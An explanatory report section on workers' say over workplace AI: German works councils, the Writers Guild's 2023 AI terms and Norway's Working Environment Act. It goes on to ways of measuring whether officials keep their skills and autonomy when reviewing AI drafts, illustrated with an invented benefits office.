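The AI Act allows member states to keep or adopt rules that protect workers better. Germany has had such rules for decades. In private firms with at least five employees, staff can elect a works council to represent them. Public offices have staff councils with broadly similar rights under separate laws.

The works council has a right of co-determination over technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. The courts have long held that this right applies if the technology could be used for such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Since most workplace software records who did what and when, the right covers a great deal of AI. If the works council and the employer can't agree, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision.

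Since 2021 the law has also mentioned AI. An employer must inform the works council in good time about plans to use AI in work processes and discuss the effects with the council. If the council has to assess an AI system, it may bring in an expert at the employer's expense. Without an expert, representatives who can't judge a system themselves have to rely on what the supplier tells the manager.

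These rights can lead to detailed agreements. At one German telecommunications company, management must consult the works council before buying new technology and must set out its digitalisation plans for the next two years. It also committed to using AI to improve the working environment.

However, the veto depends on whether the technology monitors employees, not on how it changes their jobs. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a firm from letting staff use ChatGPT, because employees used their own accounts and the employer couldn't see what they did there. By the same logic, an AI that took over all the interesting work but recorded nothing about employees would not trigger the veto. Where employees have never elected a works council, as in most small businesses, nobody can exercise these rights.

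### The screenwriters' agreement

American employers have much more freedom. If employees have a union, the employer must bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, but it can often decide alone to introduce a technology and bargain only over the effects. About one in ten employees belongs to a union. For most of the others, the employer decides, subject to some state laws on matters such as warehouse quotas and hiring software.

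A strong union can still win a great deal. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, ended a strike of 148 days with an agreement that ran until May 2026. It included these terms on AI:

- A studio could not require a writer to use AI.
- A writer could choose to use it if the studio agreed.
- A studio had to tell writers if material it gave them came from AI.
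- AI output did not count as literary material, so a studio could not use it to reduce a writer's credit or pay.

The first two terms protect method autonomy more directly than the AI Act. A German works council could seek similar terms, but it would also have to negotiate for them. The Hollywood agreement did not oblige studios to hire as many writers as before, and it covered only one occupation, whose members could stop production by refusing to work. Officials in a benefits office seldom have such power, and in many American states they may not strike.

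### Does having a say change anything?

The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment by Milanez in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (OECD, 2025). Workers, managers and works council representatives in three German manufacturing firms discussed a simulated algorithmic management system, in which design changes affected both productivity and job quality. They agreed on a design that, in their judgement, preserved the productivity gains and made the jobs better.

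The result shows that the two sides can find such a design if they discuss it together. Nobody introduced the system, so we don't know whether it would have made the firms more productive or the workers better off. Milanez calls for studies with more participants, sectors and countries. All three firms were also in Germany, and *Between control and participation* (2024) explains that German law offers favourable conditions for worker voice. A manager who knows that the works council can block a system has good reason to look for a compromise.

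Findings from real workplaces support the same conclusion. TUAC cites Nordic research in which algorithmic management did less harm where workers had substantial influence over company decisions and took part in introducing it. In the comparison of four European warehouses described earlier, workers kept more discretion at sites with strong unions or works councils. But such workplaces may differ in other ways, such as how hard it is to replace staff. A better study would introduce the same system at many sites, let staff at a randomly chosen half help design it, and compare the jobs a year later.

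### Cost and delay

Employers worry that these rights cost money and slow them down. BusinessEurope, which represents employers at EU level, warns that excessive regulation could harm competitiveness and undermine the existing dialogue with unions, according to Pape. It also considers job quality in Europe generally good. The objection about delay is especially serious for AI, because a model may be out of date by the time a committee approves it.

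In an invented example, AI drafts save the benefits office 15 minutes on each of 1,000 applications a month, or 250 hours. At €40 an hour, a three-month delay for talks with staff costs €30,000 in lost savings. But officials might point out during the talks that the system misjudges people with irregular incomes, which would lead to 50 wrong refusals a month. If half of these applicants appealed and each appeal took ten hours, the appeals would take up all 250 hours the AI saves each month.

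The talks then pay for themselves if the office would otherwise have taken more than three months to notice and correct the fault, which is quite likely because appeals arrive late. If the officials have nothing to add, the office loses the €30,000. The calculation leaves out the harm a wrong refusal does to the applicant and any improvement in the officials' jobs.

An office can avoid much of the delay by involving staff before it chooses a supplier, when changes are still easy to make. It can also agree with staff representatives in advance which later changes need their consent. A new version of the model might require only a test and a notice to staff, while using the system's records to evaluate officials would require a new agreement. Without such an agreement in advance, the representatives would have to approve every update, and they could withhold approval to win concessions on something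 unrelated.

Some evidence from outside AI suggests that employers overestimate the damage from giving workers a say. In a 2021 study, Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared German companies that had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards with similar companies that no longer had to. They found no sign that the workers' seats reduced investment. But a minority of board seats is a weaker right than a veto over software, so the study can't show how much harm a veto would do.

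### What the law leaves out

Most of these laws protect people from harms such as surveillance, unfair dismissal or unexplained wrong decisions. They do much less to keep jobs skilled or autonomous. The benefits office could appoint trained overseers, inform everybody in time and respect every applicant's rights, and still reduce its officials' work to approving drafts at a speed the software sets.

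Rights to training have a similar gap. If a German employer changes a job so much that employees' skills no longer suffice, the works council has a say in retraining them. This right helps an official learn to supervise AI, but it doesn't help her stay in practice at deciding cases herself.

Under German law, a works council can demand remedies if a change plainly contradicts established research on the humane design of work and places a particular burden on employees. Both conditions are hard to prove when a job has only become dull.

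Norway requires more of employers. Its Working Environment Act builds on the 1970s law that Trist described. Employees must take part in designing the systems used to plan and carry out their work. Employers must arrange jobs so that people can develop through them, and must emphasise self-determination, influence and professional responsibility. An official in Oslo whose job had shrunk to approving drafts would therefore have a legal argument to support her complaint. She would still have to show how much autonomy and opportunity for development her job had lost, and the Act sets no numerical standard for either.

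## How can an organisation measure whether it meets these goals?

The official in Oslo would have a stronger case if somebody had measured her job before the AI was introduced. Her employer's productivity figures won't help her, because output can stay the same or rise while skills or autonomy decline. In the invented example from the section on skills, officials' results with AI improved while their ability to work without it declined. Similarly, an official who plans her own day may finish as many applications as one whose software opens the next case for her.

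### Results with AI are a poor forecast

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, compared people's performance while AI was available with their later performance without it. The 124 participants, all graduates living in the United States, solved puzzles by putting six objects in order using five logical clues. They worked alone at first. In the next 20 minutes, two of three randomly assigned groups could give up a fraction of a point to have a simulated AI, which was always right, reveal the position of one object. In the last round, everyone worked alone again.

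In that round, people who had asked for help placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute, and those who had not placed 3.86. The researchers also used a single formula to predict everyone's score in the last round from their score in the middle round. It overestimated the AI users' scores by 0.22 objects a minute and underestimated the others' by 0.15. So if two people did equally well in the middle round, the one who had used AI would be expected to do about a tenth worse in the last round.

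People chose whether to ask for help, so this difference doesn't prove that the AI held anyone back. Comparing the randomly assigned groups is fairer, but the result is less clear. People without AI improved by 1.95 objects a minute and those with the cheapest help by 1.32, a difference that could be due to chance. The group with the cheapest help also took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle in the last round, which is harder to attribute to chance. Whatever the cause, a manager who judged people by their results with AI would have overrated those who used it.

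### What usage records leave out

Many employers can see how often their staff use AI and for which tasks. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, uses the term "stock–formation gap" for what these records miss. The stock is the skill that people already have and apply with AI's help, and formation is the growth of new skill. For example, an official who is an expert in housing may be a beginner when she moves to disability benefits. Usage records contain her tasks, her exchanges with the AI and her output, but not whether she is learning to do the new job herself.

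A study of an online learning platform, cited by Fan, shows how misleading output can be. After ChatGPT was released, students spent less time on problems that AI could solve. Their results improved in unsupervised tests but got worse in supervised ones.

More detailed records would help only partly, because the design of a tool does not determine how people use it. One official may click through a series of hints without thinking, while another checks a finished draft line by line. Fan argues only that existing data cannot show whether AI is eroding skills across society.

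### Eight heuristics

A broader check of the workplace can at least reveal conditions that make a loss likely. Herrmann and two colleagues developed eight heuristics, or rules of thumb, for this purpose. They collected 173 items from 17 papers in six fields, including job design, privacy and human-computer interaction, and grouped them into 13 categories. They then tried to assign 306 problems from 13 real cases, in areas such as health care and manufacturing, to these categories, looking for problems that fitted nowhere and categories that overlapped. They used the results to revise the 13 categories into the eight heuristics.

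Only one of the 13 cases involved AI, so Herrmann compared the heuristics with the 44 aspects of human-centred AI from his literature search and expanded the heuristics' descriptions. The table applies the heuristics, with these expanded descriptions, to an invented version of the benefits office.

| Heuristic | What the revision for AI adds | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility of the work and feedback on it | Colleagues as well as software help to explain AI results | Officials never hear how appeals end |
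| Flexibility in how people work | People can choose when to use AI, and can veto its output | Every case has to start from a draft |
| Communication | AI must not crowd out contact between people | The quota leaves no time to discuss odd drafts |
| Information exchange | People can trace what an AI result is based on | Every claim in a draft links to the file |
| Balance of effort and benefit | Overseeing AI counts as effort | A rejection costs 15 minutes and brings the official nothing |
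| Compatibility of demands, skills and technology | People and AI both go on learning | Newcomers check drafts before they can decide cases |
| Efficient division of tasks | The cost of training and controlling the AI counts too | Managers count the minutes saved but not the appeals |
| Supportive technology | People can interrupt the AI and take over | Officials can switch off the drafts when the system fails |

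This office does well on information exchange and supportive technology but badly on most of the other heuristics. The heuristics give it a list of problems to work on, but no score and no rule for resolving conflicts. Herrmann notes that people may accept some inefficiency in return for control, in which case the fifth heuristic conflicts with the seventh. He also concedes that this tradition pays too little attention to fairness towards people outside the organisation, here the applicants, and suggests that another heuristic may be necessary.

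There is little evidence that the heuristics help. *Validating a Sociotechnical Heuristic Evaluation Method* (Thewes, Kluge and Herrmann, 2019) reports an experiment with 60 participants. Individual students who knew the heuristics did not find more strengths and weaknesses in a workplace than those who did not, although their findings covered the categories more evenly.

Novices seem to need something more concrete. In *Heuristic-based Evaluation for Socio-technical Systems*, Thewes, Herrmann and Konrad turned the heuristics into 113 statements about an ideal workplace. Employees rate how closely each statement matches their own workplace on a seven-point scale. An interviewer then asks about the statements they disagree with and, because some people avoid open disagreement, about those they rated low compared with their other answers. Students have used the method with teams in six companies.

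### An index for comparing firms

Espinal Maya proposes a questionnaire that produces a score, the Workplace Augmentation Design Index. It has 36 items: eight on the AI's interface, eight on who has authority to decide, seven on the division of tasks, seven on learning, and six on psychosocial conditions such as autonomy and job insecurity. In each firm, a manager and three to five workers respond, mostly on a seven-point scale.

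The scoring first converts each answer into its distance from the average, in standard deviations. It then averages these values within each dimension, giving the manager's side and the workers' side equal weight where both answer the same items. The simplest version of the overall index is the average of the five dimensions.

A separate figure, the authority gap, is the difference between the two sides' scores on authority. Suppose the manager of the benefits office scores it at +1 and the officials at −1. The average of 0 looks ordinary, but the gap of 2 shows what Espinal Maya calls "paper authority", rights that exist in the rules but not in practice. The gap is probably the most useful part of the index, and an office could compare the two sides' answers without calculating the rest.

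The overall score has two weaknesses. First, it is relative, so if every firm in the sample reduced autonomy by the same amount, no firm's score would change. An office that wants to track its own progress should therefore keep the original answers. Second, averaging lets a good interface make up for a lack of authority, whereas in Hackman and Oldham's model low autonomy drags down the whole score.

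Nobody has yet validated the index in the field. Espinal Maya took many of the items from established questionnaires, but that does not show that the items work together. The plan is to consult experts, interview people in 10 firms, run a pilot in 30 and then survey at least 200. The final step would be to test whether the index predicts revenue per worker. Even if it does, that would not show that the index detects a loss of skill.

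### A small set of measures

An organisation can learn more from a few direct measures, provided it reads them together.

| Measure | What it can detect | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided tests | Skills that people are losing or not acquiring | Easy or familiar cases hide a loss |
| Share of planted errors caught | Reviewers who miss wrong output | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
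| Override rate, and how many overrides were right | Whether reviewers improve on the AI | The rate alone counts needless changes as success |
| Autonomy surveys before and after | Lost control over methods, timing or decisions | People get used to less, or the unhappiest have left |
| Time spent on tasks that teach | Learners who no longer attempt the work | An open file does not prove that anyone is thinking |
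| Time needed to rebuild a lost skill | How long the organisation would struggle without AI | Volunteers may relearn faster than their colleagues |

Fan recommends testing people's ability without AI, before they start using it and again after a delay, with new problems from the same field. In one experiment that Fan cites, students who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored 11 percentage points lower than the comparison group on a surprise test 45 days later. The test should also resemble the normal work. Fan compared students' assignments, for which they could use AI, with their supervised exams, but could not attribute the gap to AI because the two differed in format, stakes and timing.

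To check whether its officials are losing skill as a group, the benefits office could have 20 of them each decide 20 old applications from the file before the AI is introduced, and 20 different ones of similar difficulty every year afterwards. At 21 minutes a case, each round takes 140 hours and costs €5,600. If accuracy was 80 per cent at first, the office could detect a fall to about 74 per cent, but a smaller change might be chance. A single official's result has a margin of about 18 points either way, which makes the test much too imprecise for judging individuals.

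**Planted errors.** ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, lists "mystery shopping" exercises that use deliberately misleading information as an optional measure. The regulator also expects organisations to log when reviewers challenge or override a decision and what they considered. These records help to explain why reviewers missed an error.

An organisation can measure autonomy by asking employees the same neutral survey questions before and after it introduces AI, with separate questions about methods, timing and decisions. This is safer than asking whether AI increases their freedom to decide how to work, as in one of Espinal Maya's sample items, because they would have to remember the old job and work out what the AI changed. A team that does not have the AI yet can serve as a comparison, in case a new manager or a busy year has changed everyone's answers.

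**Time spent on tasks that teach.** Wu and colleagues measured the share of time that people spent on a puzzle before asking the AI for help. One extra minute alone, out of 20, was associated with 1.5 per cent higher accuracy and 2.5 per cent faster answers in the last round. The number of requests for help predicted neither. The researchers did not assign people to work alone for longer, so the extra time may not have caused the better results, and the link was only just distinguishable from zero. The study still suggests that the office should record how long a newcomer works on a file before she opens the draft, rather than how often she uses the AI.

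**Time needed to rebuild a skill.** The office could ask a few officials who have relied on AI drafts for years to decide cases without them, with a mentor's support, and test them every week until they reach their old level. If that takes three weeks, the office can probably cope with losing its AI supplier, but if it takes six months, the office needs some officials who stay in practice. The trial only works if someone recorded the officials' old level, and newcomers who never learned the job will need longer.

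### Why a high override rate is not in itself good

Frequent overrides do not prove that oversight works. Suppose three teams each check 1,000 draft decisions, of which 100 are wrong. The only choices are to grant or refuse, so an override corrects a wrong draft but turns a correct one into an error.

| Team | Drafts overridden | Of these, drafts that were wrong | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
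| A | 80 | 70 | 40 |
| B | 80 | 15 | 150 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 80 |

Teams A and B have the same override rate, but Team B leaves applicants worse off than if nobody had checked the AI's drafts. Team C overrides a quarter as many drafts as Team B and makes far fewer wrong decisions. CNIL (2024) warns that people can make an automated system's results worse, either by accepting its suggestions blindly or by rejecting them on principle. The override rate should also fall when the AI improves, because there is less to correct.

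To find out which overrides were right, the office can have a second official decide a random sample of cases without seeing the draft or the first official's decision. The sample must include approved drafts, since that is where the missed errors are.

A very low rate of disagreement with the AI does not prove failure either. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarises the regulator's early view that organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the AI and cannot show that they really assessed its output. The second condition is essential because a careful reviewer of a very good AI will agree with it nearly every time.

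Averages can also hide cursory reviews of one type of decision. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes recruitment in which a manager properly assesses the successful candidates but rejects others with a click because of a low automated score. The benefits office should therefore report review times and errors separately for grants and refusals.

Checklists cannot replace these figures, because an office could meet every item and still resemble team B. They can still help to find weaknesses. The EDPS (2026), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, offers them a checklist for assessing how mature their human oversight is. According to the law firm DLA Piper, it covers training, logs, performance indicators, the authority to override and the analysis of what caused a failure. An office that lacks these things has probably found a weakness.

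### When measurement turns into surveillance

Most of these measures need records of what individuals do. A log of how long each official reads before opening a draft can show whether newcomers are learning, but a manager could also use it to pick out the slowest officials, which would reduce the autonomy the office is trying to measure.

The figures would also become less reliable. If managers set a target for overrides, officials can meet it by changing drafts that were fine. If managers reward time spent on a file, officials will leave files open.

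An employer could adapt the safeguards Fan proposes for research on students. Students give consent and can refuse without penalty. Researchers, not teachers, control the data and keep it only for a limited time, and nobody uses the results for important decisions about individuals. Fan also wants checks on whether software that classifies people's use of AI misjudges some groups, especially multilingual people and those with disabilities.

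In the benefits office, an analyst outside the officials' line of management could hold the individual results, and managers would see only figures for groups of, say, ten or more. Consent is a weaker safeguard at work than in a research project, because an official may not feel free to refuse her employer, so it would be better to agree the rules with staff representatives as well. Voluntary tests also make the results look too good, because officials who suspect they have lost their skill are the most likely to stay away.

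An employer cannot ignore an official who makes many harmful decisions, and the ICO expects organisations to be able to review or overturn decisions if one reviewer goes badly wrong. The office can catch such problems through ordinary quality checks on real cases, which officials know about. If it also used the skill tests for discipline, officials would have good reason to rehearse for them or avoid them, and the office would no longer find out whether officials could manage without the AI.
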